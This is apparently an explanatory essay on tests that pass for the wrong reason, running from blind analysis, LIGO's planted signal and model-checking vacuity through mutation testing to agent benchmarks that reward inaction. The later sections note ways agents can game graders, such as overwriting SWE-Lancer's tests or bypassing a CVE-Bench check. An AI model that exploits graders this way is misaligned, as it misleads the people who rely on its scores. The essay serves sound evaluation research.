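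According to UBC's physics lecture slides *Blind Analyses*, Frank Dunnington published one of the earliest blind analyses in 1932, when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass while keeping one angle in his apparatus hidden from himself until the end. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) traces the method's use in particle physics to Luis Alvarez, who noticed that a group claiming to have found free quarks was making several corrections to its data and choosing which experimental runs to accept. Alvarez suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks.

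The psychologist MacCoun and the physicist Perlmutter (2015) proposed in *Nature* that biologists and social scientists adopt blind analysis. Perlmutter explained in PsyPost's *‘Blind analysis’ could reduce bias in social science, biology research* (2015) that blinding makes people look for errors whether or not the result is surprising. Blinding can be as simple as asking a colleague to shuffle the labels on the experimental groups. MacCoun and Perlmutter acknowledged that scientists have little incentive to adopt a method that makes desirable results harder to obtain. They also wanted researchers to test how well different kinds of blinding work.

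In a randomised experiment, applicants for research jobs at a large economic organisation did a coding task in which a simple error gave either an expected or an unexpected result. They were almost 20% more likely to catch the error when the result was unexpected.

Other evidence comes from comparing scientists' measurements when they knew which group they were measuring and when they did not. In *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results*, an experimenter measured connections between nerve cells in tissue slices from normal mice and from mice with a model of the disease ALS. Without knowing which mice were which, the experimenter found no significant difference. When the same person analysed the slices again with the labels visible, the connections in the diseased mice measured about 20% smaller. This evidence comes from only one experimenter, who did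 not know that blinding was the subject of the study.

Comparisons across many studies give mixed results on whether blinding changes outcomes. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* paired blind experiments with similar non-blind ones, and the non-blind experiment had the larger effect in 53 of 83 pairs. *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials* combined 28 reviews with 7,140 comparisons and found no overall difference. Blinding slightly changed the results for behavioural outcomes but not for the volume of damaged brain tissue. One explanation is that scoring an animal's behaviour leaves more room for judgement than measuring a volume. All these studies concern blind measurement, so they are only indirect evidence about hiding the final answer from an analyst.

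In physics the evidence for bias is also indirect. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call it "at least circumstantial". *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) discusses four quantities whose early measurements agreed better with the averages of their day than with the values accepted later. Bias could explain this, but so could an error built into the older techniques, since the values shifted when much more accurate techniques arrived. The paper also argues that blinding can hamper the search for systematic errors and stop people from noticing unexpected events in the hidden data.

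A blind analysis can still be wrong, which is its main limitation for someone worried about broken runs. The team with the image model might hide the difference in accuracy from itself, check everything it could think of and never look at the compression setting. Blinding would make the team equally careful whatever the answer, but it would not show that the experiment could detect a loss of accuracy.

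### Negative controls and a planted gravitational wave

A *negative control* is a test on a case known to lack the effect or flaw, run to check that the method doesn't report it anyway. It guards against false alarms but can't expose a method that never reports anything, because reporting nothing is the correct result. The script with the misspelt path would pass a negative control, since it would print "0 failed" on a billing program known to be sound. A script that always reported a double charge would pass a positive control, so a tester needs both kinds.

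The physicists who searched for gravitational waves in 2009 and 2010 used both. These waves are tiny distortions of space that nobody had yet detected directly. The physicists used the LIGO detectors in Washington State and Louisiana and the Virgo detector in Italy to look for signals that reached at least two sites at almost the same time. For a negative control, they shifted one site's data in time by more than a wave takes to travel between the sites. Any match in the shifted data had to be coincidental noise, so they could count how often noise produced a match as strong as a candidate signal.

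As a positive control, a few members had permission to secretly insert fake signals by moving the detectors' mirrors. They could also insert none, and LIGO's plan for an earlier test drew the number of signals at random, with a 37% chance of zero. If analysts had known there was a signal, they could have kept searching until they found it, which they might not have done with real data.

On 16 September 2010 the scientists on duty saw what looked like two dense stars or black holes spiralling together. They nicknamed it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, and alerted astronomers to look for an afterglow. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011), the analysts first shifted the data 100 times, which showed only that noise would produce such a strong match less than once in 23 years. They then tried every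 shift in five-second steps on four months of data, equivalent to about 200,000 years of observation. They found five matches at least as strong, or one in 40,000 years. A false alarm could have appeared in any of the search's six categories, so they divided 40,000 by six and got about one in 7,000 years.

All five matches paired the candidate's own signal at one site with noise at the other. When the analysts removed eight seconds of data around the candidate, no match was as strong. If the candidate was real, the negative control had contained part of the effect it was supposed to exclude, so the estimate was too cautious.

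After an independent committee reviewed the paper announcing the discovery, the collaborations' members voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. On 14 March 2011, with 300 people in a California meeting room and another 100 on video, they opened the envelope that would show whether the signal was real. According to LIGO, it was a fake. The analysts had found it despite two mistakes by the team that inserted it. That team had used an outdated model of the waves and got a sign wrong at one detector, which made the source appear to be in the wrong part of the sky.

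*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports an earlier test that revealed a weakness outside the detection method. A fake signal arrived while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the Louisiana detector. A filter for noisy periods discarded that stretch of data, so the signal was missing from the main list of candidates. A test that began after the filter would have missed this problem. The physicists had planned to search the discarded periods too, but the details of the fake signal came out first. They judged afterwards that they would probably have pursued the signal.

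### Effects of another size or kind

A positive control shows only that a method can detect effects similar to the one in the control. If an old drug beats placebo by 20 points in a three-arm trial, the trial could detect a 20-point advantage, but a new drug with a 3-point advantage might still look no better than placebo. Likewise, a placebo period of a few weeks can show that a trial can detect short-term effects, but not effects that take a year to appear.

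Gravitational-wave physicists account for signal size by measuring a search's sensitivity to a range of signals. For *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the second joint LIGO-Virgo run* (2012), they added simulated signals of many shapes and strengths to the data and counted how many the search recovered. At 3,799 hertz, a signal had to be about 16 times as strong as a similar one at 235 hertz to have an even chance of detection. The search detected no real bursts, so they used these recovery rates to set an upper limit on how often bursts occur. At 90% confidence, the limit is 2.3/(εT), where T is the observation time and ε is the share of signals of a given shape and strength that the search recovers. This is the rule of three with a different confidence level and an allowance for sensitivity. With 1.74 years of data, the limit is 1.3 bursts a year for signals strong enough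 that the search would catch nearly all of them, and 2.6 a year for signals it would catch half the time.

Whether a search detects a signal also depends on the kind of signal. The one-in-7,000-years figure for the Big Dog came from a search that compared the data with predicted waveforms for merging stars and black holes. The burst search, which made no assumption about the waveform, flagged the Big Dog within minutes. But its final analysis estimated that noise would produce something similar about once every 1.1 years, far more often than its threshold of once in eight years allowed. The earlier test also included a fake burst lasting about 12 milliseconds, which the merger search did not identify as a significant candidate because it was not designed to find bursts.

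## Why do software testers distrust a test that passes?

Chip designers can use a *model checker*, which takes a description of a design and a rule, and works out whether the rule holds in every sequence of states that the design can go through. The model checker prints a sequence that breaks the rule if there is one, and otherwise the result is a mathematical proof that the rule holds.

Suppose several parts of a chip share one memory, and each must request access before using it. A common rule for such a design is "every request is eventually granted". If a wiring mistake keeps the request signal permanently off, no request can occur, so none goes ungranted, and the model checker correctly reports that the rule holds. It would report the same even if the designer had also left out the circuit that grants requests.

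Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, trace the problem to a 1994 paper by Beatty and Bryant, who called it "antecedent failure". Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa formalized it in 1997. A rule holds *vacuously* in a design if it has a part that any other statement could replace without making the rule fail. In the chip with no requests, the part about granting can be replaced this way, since "Every request eventually erases the memory" also holds there.

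If the part occurs only once in the rule, the model checker only needs to try the most demanding replacement. The most demanding requirement after a request is an impossible one, so the model checker replaces "granted" with "false". The new rule can hold only in a design where no requests occur, so if it holds, the original pass was vacuous.

A pass can also be independent of the other half of the rule, the request. In *Vacuity in Testing*, Ball and Kupferman also replace the request, which leaves the stronger rule "a grant always comes sooner or later". A chip that grants access in rotation, whether or not anyone asks, satisfies this rule, so its pass is also vacuous, though the designer may have wanted the rotation.

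Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the description of the chip's surroundings. For formulas that passed non-vacuously, their tool printed a *witness*, an example sequence such as a request followed by a grant. Reading the witnesses revealed a problem in about 10% of those formulas. The figures come from the experience of one company's engineers, who published no sample of the designs or formulas behind them. They also describe first runs, when mistakes are most common.

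Researchers have since disagreed about how to define a vacuous pass. Suppose a circuit has one signal, which is always on, and the rule is "if the signal is on now, it will be on at the next step". Any statement about that signal alone is either always true or always false, so the rule stays true whichever one replaces "the signal is on", and the pass is vacuous under the original definition. If an engineer adds an unrelated blinking light to the model, replacing "the signal is on" with "the light is on" makes the rule false, so the pass is no longer vacuous. Gurfinkel and Chechik proposed a definition that is unaffected by such additions. It agrees with the original definition when the part being replaced occurs only once in the rule.

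### An assertion that has to fail

Certora makes a tool for verifying smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A user writes a rule with requirements, which limit the cases it covers, and assertions, which should be true in all of those cases. The tool then looks for a case that meets the requirements but breaks an assertion. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives the example of a rule that requires x to be greater than 2 and less than 1, then asserts that f(x) equals 2. No number meets both requirements, so the rule passes whatever f does.

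Contradictions are usually harder to see. In another of Certora's examples, a rule deposits money, transfers an amount to an empty account, and asserts that the account then has a positive balance. The rule uses the same variable for the circumstances of both calls, including how much money the caller attaches. The deposit fails unless the caller attaches money, and the transfer fails if the caller does. The calls can never both succeed, so the assertion is never tested.

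Certora's *Common Pitfalls* explains that the tool exposes such rules by checking each rule twice. In the second run, it removes all the assertions and puts a single `assert false` at the end. Any case that reaches the end breaks this assertion, so a sound rule must fail the second run. If the rule passes again, no case reaches the end, and the first pass was meaningless. The second run is a positive control that requires no knowledge of the contract, because `assert false` is wrong for every program.

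Certora's *Checking Specifications* warns that the `assert false` check is not a good measure of coverage. A case may reach an assertion that could never fail. One rule in the guide is supposed to check that a transfer moves money. It records the receiver's balance after the transfer, then asserts that the balance is no greater than the recorded figure, which compares the balance with itself. The `assert false` run would fail as it should, so the rule would look sound. Certora has a separate check for this mistake, which drops the requirements and operations and tests whether the assertion is true on its own.

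### Errors that vanish before the output

A model checker covers every case, but ordinary tests try only some, so they have an additional way to pass vacuously. Ball and Kupferman call a pass *strongly* vacuous if the system can never produce the situation the rule is about, and *weakly* vacuous if the system can produce it but the chosen tests don't. The test that tried to log in with suspended accounts used a database that had none, so its pass was weakly vacuous. Adding one suspended account would have repaired the test.

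A test can also run faulty code and still pass, which testers call *coincidental correctness*. For a test to reveal a fault, it must run the faulty line, the line must put the program into a wrong state, and the error must reach the output. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad et al., 2018) illustrates this with a function that should return the median of three numbers. One line picks the second number instead of the first. The inputs 2, 1 and 3 return 1 instead of 2, so that test fails. The inputs 3, 3 and 5 run the same line, but the test passes because the first two numbers are equal.

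In that case the program never enters a wrong state. In a stronger form of coincidental correctness, it does enter one, but the error doesn't reach the output. For example, a shop's program might calculate an order as £62 when the right total is £60, then display only that the order is over £50 and qualifies for free delivery.

Masri and colleagues ran 19,873 tests on 148 versions of ten mostly small programs, each version with a fault planted by researchers. In 15.7% of the tests an error arose and vanished, and in another 56.4% the faulty code ran without causing an error. Abou Assi and colleagues later studied 395 real bugs in six Java libraries. For each bug, they wrote code that recorded whether a test reached the bug and whether the program's state went wrong. Only 930 test runs failed. In 35,466 an error arose and vanished, and in 56,274 the faulty code ran without causing an error.

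Most of these runs came from one library, Closure, whose tests exercise unusually large parts of the program. Excluding Closure lowers the number of vanished errors per failed test from 38 to 7, but even then, only about 4% of the test runs that entered a faulty method detected the bug.

These tests ran as their developers wrote them, so they are examples of low sensitivity, not broken runs. Errors vanished more often in tests that covered more of the program, probably because a longer route to the output has more steps that discard information. Abou Assi and colleagues also traced errors in nine faulty versions of two other programs. Every error that vanished did so after the faulty function had finished, so a test that checked the function's own results could have caught it.

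### Tests that check nothing

Some tests pass because they never make a comparison. *Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2018) gave its name to tests that contain assertions but show up green in the test report without executing any of them. One example, from the programming language Pharo, tested a method that writes out a collection with commas between the elements. The test called the method, split the resulting text at the commas, and looped over the pieces to assert that each matched the original element.

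The programmer had misunderstood how Pharo writes to text. The variable that should have held the result stayed empty, so there were no pieces to loop over, and the only assertion, which was inside the loop, never ran. Someone reported this in February 2013. Because the test passed, the maintainers closed the report without doing anything, and the test was still there at the end of 2017.

Delplanque and colleagues argue that such a test is worse than none. Tools that measure *coverage*, the share of the code that runs during testing, show an untested method as a gap. The rotten test runs the method, so the gap disappears from the coverage figures.

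Their detection tool first checks whether each test contains assertions, including in the helper methods it calls. It then runs the test and records whether an assertion executes. Both steps are necessary because developers sometimes deliberately write a test with no assertions, just to see whether the program crashes. The tool raises false alarms when a test contains an assertion that should never run, such as one that reports a failure if the program accepts forbidden input.

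The team's 2019 paper, also called *Rotten Green Tests*, applied the tool to 19,905 tests in mature Pharo projects and found 294 rotten ones, or 1.5%. Rotten tests also occur in Java and Python, and some have hidden real bugs. In *Rotten Green Tests in Google Test*, Robinson (2023) built detection into that popular C++ testing framework and found 183 rotten assertions in the tests of LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, and one in the framework's own tests. The Pharo and LLVM figures can't be compared directly because the first counts whole tests and the second counts single assertions.

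An assertion can also be too weak to detect that the code does nothing. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of a small program that stores a number, starting at 0. One method adds to the number and another reports whether it is even. The test adds 6 and asserts that the result is even. This runs every line of the program, so coverage is 100%. But if someone deletes the contents of the adding method, the number stays at 0, which is also even, and the test still passes.

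Researchers call a method *pseudo-tested* if tests run it but none fails when its whole body is removed. They looked for such methods in 14 open-source Java projects by emptying one method at a time and rerunning the tests that used it. If a method had to return a value, they tried two fixed values, such as 0 and 1, and counted the method as pseudo-tested only if every test passed with both.

In the six projects with unit tests, which examine small pieces of code, an average of 11% of methods were pseudo-tested. In the eight with system tests, which run a large part of the program and check the end result, the average was 35%, and one project reached 71%. The two kinds of test came from different projects, so other differences between the projects may explain part of the gap. But the gap fits the finding that errors vanish more often in tests that cover more code.

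*A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment on 21 Java projects. Every project had pseudo-tested methods. They made up 9% of methods overall (2,540 of 28,808), and between 1% and 46% in individual projects. The project with 46% reads and writes scientific images. Most of its pseudo-tested methods add optional details to medical images, and the tests never check for those details.

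Several of the cases that they examined by hand resemble broken runs:

- One method should send the same data to two outputs, and its test checked that the outputs were equal. With the method's body deleted, both were empty, and therefore equal.
- A test for a forbidden operation tried the operation and caught the resulting error. If no error occurred, the test passed anyway.
- In a logic solver, 68 tests ran a method that speeds up the search. The answers were the same with or without the method, so no test noticed when it was gone.
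- One test called a method on pairs of names and ignored the answers. When the researchers added the missing assertion, they found that one of the test's own pairs was wrong.

Lead developers of three projects reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods and considered only 30 worth more testing. The others included automatically generated code, debugging messages and methods too simple to need a test. So the 9% counts what the tests would miss, and a much smaller share would concern the developers.

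### Breaking the program on purpose

Emptying a method is a crude version of *mutation testing*, which researchers first proposed in the 1970s. A vacuity check changes the rule and leaves the design alone. Mutation testing leaves the tests alone and plants faults in the program. Take a function that returns the larger of two numbers:

```python
def larger(a, b):
    result = a
    if b > a:
        result = b
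    return result
```

The tester first checks that the existing tests pass on the original function. Suppose there is only one test, which asserts that `larger(5, 3)` is 5. A program then makes copies of the function, called *mutants*, each with one small change, and runs the test on every mutant. A test that fails on a mutant has *killed* it. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

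| Change | `larger(5, 3)` should be 5 | `larger(3, 5)` should be 5 |
|---|---|---|
| `b > a` becomes `b < a` | Returns 3, killed | Returns 3, killed |
| `result = b` becomes `result = a` | Returns 5, survives | Returns 3, killed |
| `return result` becomes `return 0` | Returns 0, killed | Returns 0, killed |
| `b > a` becomes `b >= a` | Returns 5, survives | Returns 5, survives |

The first test kills two of the four mutants, a score of 50%. The mutant with `result = a` survives because it always returns the first number, and no test has a larger second number. The tester adds the test `larger(3, 5)`, which kills this mutant and raises the score to 75%.

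The last mutant differs from the original only when the two numbers are equal. It then returns `b` instead of `a`, but these are the same number, so the mutant is not a fault and no test can kill it. It is an *equivalent mutant*, and if the tester leaves it out, the score is 100%. No general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, so people often have to judge the survivors themselves.

Mutation testing exposes weak tests that score well on coverage. A test that called `larger(3, 5)` and ignored the answer would run all five lines of the function and kill no mutants. The billing script with the misspelt path would kill none either. A score of zero on a program with many mutants is a strong sign that the tests are not running or not checking anything. A high score is harder to interpret, partly because the planted faults may not resemble real ones.

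Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing time, because every mutant needs its own test runs. Emptying whole methods requires far fewer runs. *Descartes* (2018), which describes a tool for this, discusses one method where two such changes were enough to show that the tests did not properly check the result, while an ordinary mutation tool generated 45 mutants. Emptying methods misses finer gaps, though. In another of the paper's examples, tests failed when the method's contents were removed but not when a constant inside it was changed.

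Ordinary mutation testing can give a perfect score to tests that still pass when a method's entire contents are deleted. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found such a method in jsoup, a library for processing web pages. It had 69 mutants and a mutation score of 100%, because every mutant made the program crash, which counts as a kill. When they deleted the method's contents, nothing crashed and the tests passed, because the tests detected only crashes in that method.

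### When a solver answers "unsatisfiable"

Many verification tools use a logic solver to search for counterexamples. The simplest kind, a *SAT solver*, takes a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables and looks for values that meet them all. To look for a bug, an engineer writes conditions that describe the program and adds one that describes the bad behaviour. If the solver returns "satisfiable", the program can misbehave, and the solver prints the values that cause the misbehaviour. Anyone can quickly check those values against the conditions, even if the search took days.

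The engineer usually hopes for "unsatisfiable", which means no values produce the bad behaviour. This answer comes with no values to check, and a bug that makes a solver skip part of the search can easily produce it.

In competitions between solvers, one that wrongly skipped part of the search would look fast, and the organisers could catch its mistake only if they knew a solution or another solver found one. From 2013 the SAT Competition had tracks in which "unsatisfiable" counted only with a proof that a separate program could check. It later required such proofs in its main track.

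A small example shows how the proofs work. A host has four conditions for a dinner:

1. Ann or Bob comes.
2. If Ann comes, Bob comes.
3. If Bob comes, Ann comes.
4. Ann and Bob do not both come.

A solver could give a proof with just one intermediate step, "Bob comes". The checker tests this step by assuming that Bob stays away. The first condition then requires Ann to come, and the second requires Bob to come if she does, which is a contradiction. The checker accepts the step and adds it to the list. With Bob coming, the third condition requires Ann to come and the fourth rules it out, so no guest list is possible.

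Real proofs have the same form but can have many millions of steps. The solver records its intermediate conclusions during its search, and the checker can confirm each one without information about how the solver found it. The checker can be a much simpler program than the solver, and researchers have formally verified some checkers. The drawback is the size of the proofs. In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which is about colouring whole numbers, with a proof that took up about 200 terabytes.

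A checked proof rules out a solver error, but it shows only that the conditions contradict each other. Certora's rule requiring x to be both greater than 2 and less than 1 would have a valid proof, just as a theorem with contradictory hypotheses does. Because the contradiction is in the requirements, the proof would work for any contract, and it would take the `assert false` run to reveal that.

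## How often do agent benchmarks give credit for doing nothing?

Benchmarks for AI agents are software tests too, and agents can pass some of their tasks for the wrong reason. Each benchmark gives an agent tasks in a simulated environment, and a program grades each attempt, often by checking only the environment's final state. For example, a task might provide a copy of an airline's booking database, tools for reading and changing it, and a simulated customer who wants to move a flight to the next day. When the conversation ends, the program compares the database with a reference copy that contains the correct changes, and the agent passes if the two match.

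*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computers, and AndroidWorld, which tests them on phones, among the benchmarks that grade the final state. This method prevents an agent from passing just by claiming that it moved a flight, and lets it reach the right result by any route.

When the right outcome is to change nothing, the reference copy is identical to the starting database. Any agent that leaves the database unchanged then passes, even if it does nothing. Safety tests that grade the final state have the same weakness if the attack never reaches the agent.

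### The non-refundable ticket

In the benchmark τ-bench, agents serve the customers of an airline and a retailer. Some of the tasks are impossible on purpose. A customer may ask to change a non-refundable ticket, for instance, and the agent should look up the ticket, apply the airline's rules and refuse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed these tasks. If the grade depends only on the database, very different attempts get the same result:

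| What the agent does | Database | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the ticket, applies the rules and refuses | Unchanged | Pass |
| Sends an empty reply | Unchanged | Pass |
| Looks up the wrong customer, finds no ticket and gives up | Unchanged | Pass |
| Tells the customer that the ticket is changed, but never changes it | Unchanged | Pass |
| Changes the ticket | Changed | Fail |

Impossible tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. The agent with the empty responses is an *inert baseline*, an agent or submission that takes no action, which evaluators score to see how much credit it can get for doing nothing. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%. By the same rule, an inert agent would pass the impossible retail tasks.

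In another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the grading program only checks whether the reply contains a piece of text from the database. An agent that printed the whole database without understanding the task would pass these too, bringing the airline total to 40%.

Zhu and colleagues describe the 38% as an overestimate of performance, but it is the credit available for doing nothing, and a real agent may have earned some of that credit by refusing for the right reason. The GPT-4o agent scored 35%, so it must have made wrong changes in at least some of the impossible tasks. Its success rate on the possible tasks could be anywhere from 0%, if all 35 points came from impossible tasks, to 56% (35 of 62 points), if none did.

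The uncertainty shrinks as scores rise. An agent that scores 60% overall could have solved between 35% and 97% of the possible tasks, but one that scores 95% must have solved at least 92% of them. The fault therefore distorts comparisons between weak agents the most. A benchmark could remove the ambiguity by reporting separate scores for possible and impossible tasks.

A broken run gets credit in the same way as an agent that does nothing. If the booking tools never loaded and the benchmark still graded the run, the agent couldn't change anything and would score 38% on the airline tasks.

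τ-bench has a successor, τ²-bench, which either compares the final database with a reference or checks assertions written for the task, as Bellibatlu and colleagues describe. An unchanged database would still satisfy the comparison whenever the reference is unchanged. An assertion could demand more, but only if its author thought to include the demand. The 38% therefore can't be carried over to τ²-bench, and the move to a new version is no evidence that the problem has gone. Running the inert agent on τ²-bench would settle the question cheaply.

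### Empty replies, missing submissions and a world without causes

WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has tasks whose correct answer is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the language model grading these tasks marks an empty reply as correct.

As in ordinary software testing, badly chosen inputs can also let a worthless program pass. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a program that should replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass. State left over from an earlier run can also cause false passes, since an agent could get credit for moving a flight that an earlier agent had already moved. Zhu and colleagues advise clearing the environment completely before each task.

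In *DrugTargetWorld*, Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave partial credit for naming no proteins. Their benchmark simulates medical data on 54,000 people, and agents have to work out which proteins cause heart disease. The researchers built 20 of these data sets, called worlds. In one, the null world, no protein causes the disease, so the right answer is to name none.

In the null world, an agent that names a protein as a cause normally gets no points for identifying targets. An agent that names no causes can list proteins that only look like causes and give the reason each one is misleading, and it gets 30 points multiplied by the share of that list that is correct. If it submits neither causes nor a list, it gets 15 points.

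An agent that does the analysis but gets less than half of its list right scores lower than one that submits nothing. Reserving half the points for evidence of work is still a sensible idea.

The grading program also treats a missing submission as an empty one, although the instructions warned agents that an attempt without a submission "scores nothing". Nine agents each tried the null world three times. Eight of these 27 attempts earned the 15 points, and six of the eight had no submission.

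The 15 points for submitting nothing in the null world add only 0.75 to an average over 20 worlds. That hardly matters for leading agents such as Claude Opus 5, which averaged about 40 out of 100. The weakest agent, Devstral Small, averaged 0.81 and did not correctly identify a cause in any world. It got 0.75 of those points for identifying targets, and they must all have come from the null world. Margolis and colleagues also propose using their worlds to train agents, in which case the null world would reward an agent for submitting nothing.

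In other cases, doing nothing is wrong and the scoring has a bug. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined the records of an agent that had to summarise a book chapter for a benchmark called WildClawBench. The agent read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the grading program gave it full marks. When Shao and colleagues enforced the validity check, the score fell from 1 to 0. They found no sign that the agent had tried to exploit the bug.

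### How common is the fault?

The closest thing to a survey is the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, which Zhu and colleagues compiled from 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. The checklist covers how developers report results and two kinds of validity. A benchmark has *task validity* if an agent can solve a task exactly when it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. It has *outcome validity* if a passing grade means that the agent succeeded. τ-bench violates task validity when it passes empty responses, because an agent can then pass without being able to read a ticket.

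The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in their reporting. Many of these flaws have nothing to do with inaction. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent can score 100% without solving a task, but only by finding and overwriting the benchmark's tests. Other flaws make agents look worse than they are. Changes to websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

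At least two of the ten benchmarks, τ-bench and WebArena, gave credit for empty replies. The researchers chose the ten for their popularity and to cover a range of abilities, so two in ten is not an estimate of the rate among benchmarks in general.

Benchmarks differ even more in how much credit they give for doing nothing than in whether they give any. Doing nothing is the right answer in 38% of tasks in one half of τ-bench, 6% in the other half, and one world in 20 in DrugTargetWorld. For WebArena, Zhu and colleagues estimate that scores are between 1.4% and 5.2% too high, but this figure also covers replies that pass despite containing irrelevant material. An average of these numbers would be little help in estimating the credit given by a benchmark outside the sample.

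No one seems to have counted the tasks in current benchmarks that give credit for doing nothing. Counting every task whose answer is "impossible" or "no action" would be a start, but it would not give the score of an agent that does nothing. A benchmark might require the agent to say that the task is impossible, so an empty reply would fail. To find the score, someone would have to run a do-nothing agent on each benchmark, or at least read its grading rules.

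Even a complete set of inert baselines would not show how often real agents get credit for doing nothing. Shao and colleagues offer some evidence. They audited 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks, and many of the records came from strong models such as Claude Opus 4.8. In the audits that covered every record, they found 352 misleading scores. In 303 of these, the agent could find the answer in a public source. Only six came from faults in the scoring process, the category that includes full marks for an empty submission.

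This suggests that strong agents rarely get credit for doing nothing, at least on those benchmarks. Weak agents probably get it more often, because they more often fail to submit anything. In DrugTargetWorld, Claude Opus 5 made a usable submission in all 60 of its attempts, while Devstral Small failed to make one in 54 of 60. For WildClawBench, Shao and colleagues examined only records that already looked suspicious, so the empty summary shows that the fault exists but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

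*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 runs from five benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena. Two language models reviewed the full record of every run, and human reviewers checked 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed. The benchmark's verdict was wrong in 23 runs (15.3%). In 16 of these the agent had succeeded but the benchmark failed it, and in the other seven the task itself was broken.

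However, the benchmarks had scored all 150 runs as failures. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their audit could not estimate how many recorded successes were false. An agent that passed by doing nothing would never have entered the sample. If maintainers correct only the mistakes that such audits can reveal, scores will rise while the undeserved passes remain.

### Grading submissions that deserve nothing

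Developers can check for this fault by submitting nothing to their own benchmark. Pan, Panzeri and colleagues (2026) did this in *BIABench* for 16 tasks in which agents analyse microscope images from published studies. For each task they graded an empty folder and a folder with only a report, which described a complete analysis but came with no results. Both scored zero on every task.

The report mattered because BIABench has a second score, in which a language model judges how well the agent carried out the analysis. The judge found no evidence for any item on its list and gave no score, but one that accepted descriptions without evidence might have given the report a high mark.

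A broken grading program that gave everything zero would also have passed these two checks. The researchers therefore submitted the correct answers too, as a positive control. These scored about 1 on every task except one, which had no reference answer to submit.

Giving an empty folder zero doesn't show that a benchmark can detect most failed analyses, because most of them produce files. Pan and colleagues list 47 runs that delivered the required output but scored below 0.1, and 32 of those ended with a message that the work was complete. BIABench detected these failures by comparing the output with reference answers. A benchmark that checked only whether the files existed would have passed all 47 runs, even though it would also have given an empty folder zero.

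In one BIABench task, a broken analysis could match part of the answer key. The agent measures how strongly a coronavirus protein gathers at a structure inside infected cells, then compares successive stages of infection. The published study found no significant difference in the first comparison and significant differences in the other two. An analysis too noisy to detect any difference would probably match the study on the first comparison. Scoring an empty folder can't show how much credit that match earns, because the folder contains no comparisons.

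An inert baseline also can't detect faults that appear only when an agent acts. MedAgentBench tests agents on simulated patient records. When an agent asks to change a record, the benchmark replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but Bellibatlu and colleagues found that no code makes the change. The benchmark's paper describes this simplification, but the agent isn't told about it. The grading program checks the agent's request and never reads the record. An agent that sent no request would fail, as it should, so an inert baseline would not reveal that the records never change.

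*Random baselines* can reveal credit that inert ones miss. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents complete ten psychology experiments in a web browser. They also wrote a program without a language model that pressed a random valid key on each trial, and ran it ten times per experiment. The benchmark scores whether the agent finished, how accurate it was compared with people, and whether its answers showed patterns typical of human behaviour.

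The random program passed every completion check. None of the four AI models in the main comparison did, and the best scored 0.936 out of 1. The researchers had switched off the response deadlines for the AI models, so an agent that pressed nothing would have been stuck on the first screen and scored badly on completion. Using such an agent as the baseline would have hidden the fact that finishing requires no ability.

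The random program scored 0.159 on accuracy, which is what an agent would get if it were one standard deviation below the average person on every measure. It scored 0.184 on human patterns, partly because an effect earns half credit if it points in the expected direction without being statistically significant, and random answers often point the right way by chance. The AI models averaged 0.345 and 0.490 in the sessions with enough data to measure these patterns, much better than chance.

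The combined score is less clear. It weights completion at 15%, accuracy at 35% and human patterns at 50%, with an adjustment for two experiments that have no accuracy score. With these weights, the random program gets at least 30 points out of 100. Alibaba's Qwen3 model averaged 26.4 over all its sessions, mostly because it often failed to finish. Fernandez and colleagues print the random program's results beside those of the models, so readers can see that 30 is a poor score.

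A check that every agent passes is as suspect as a high random baseline. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications, and one of its checks was supposed to show that the agent had made an application contact a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently passed this check in trial runs. The agents could reach the server directly, without attacking the application. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers blocked that route.

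The baseline has to suit the grading rule. Suppose τ-bench required the agent to refuse the ticket change in words. An empty reply would then fail, so the inert baseline would score zero on these tasks. But an agent that refused every request would pass, and so would one that wrote "I can't do that" because its booking tools had not loaded. The score would still not show whether an agent refused because of the airline's rules.

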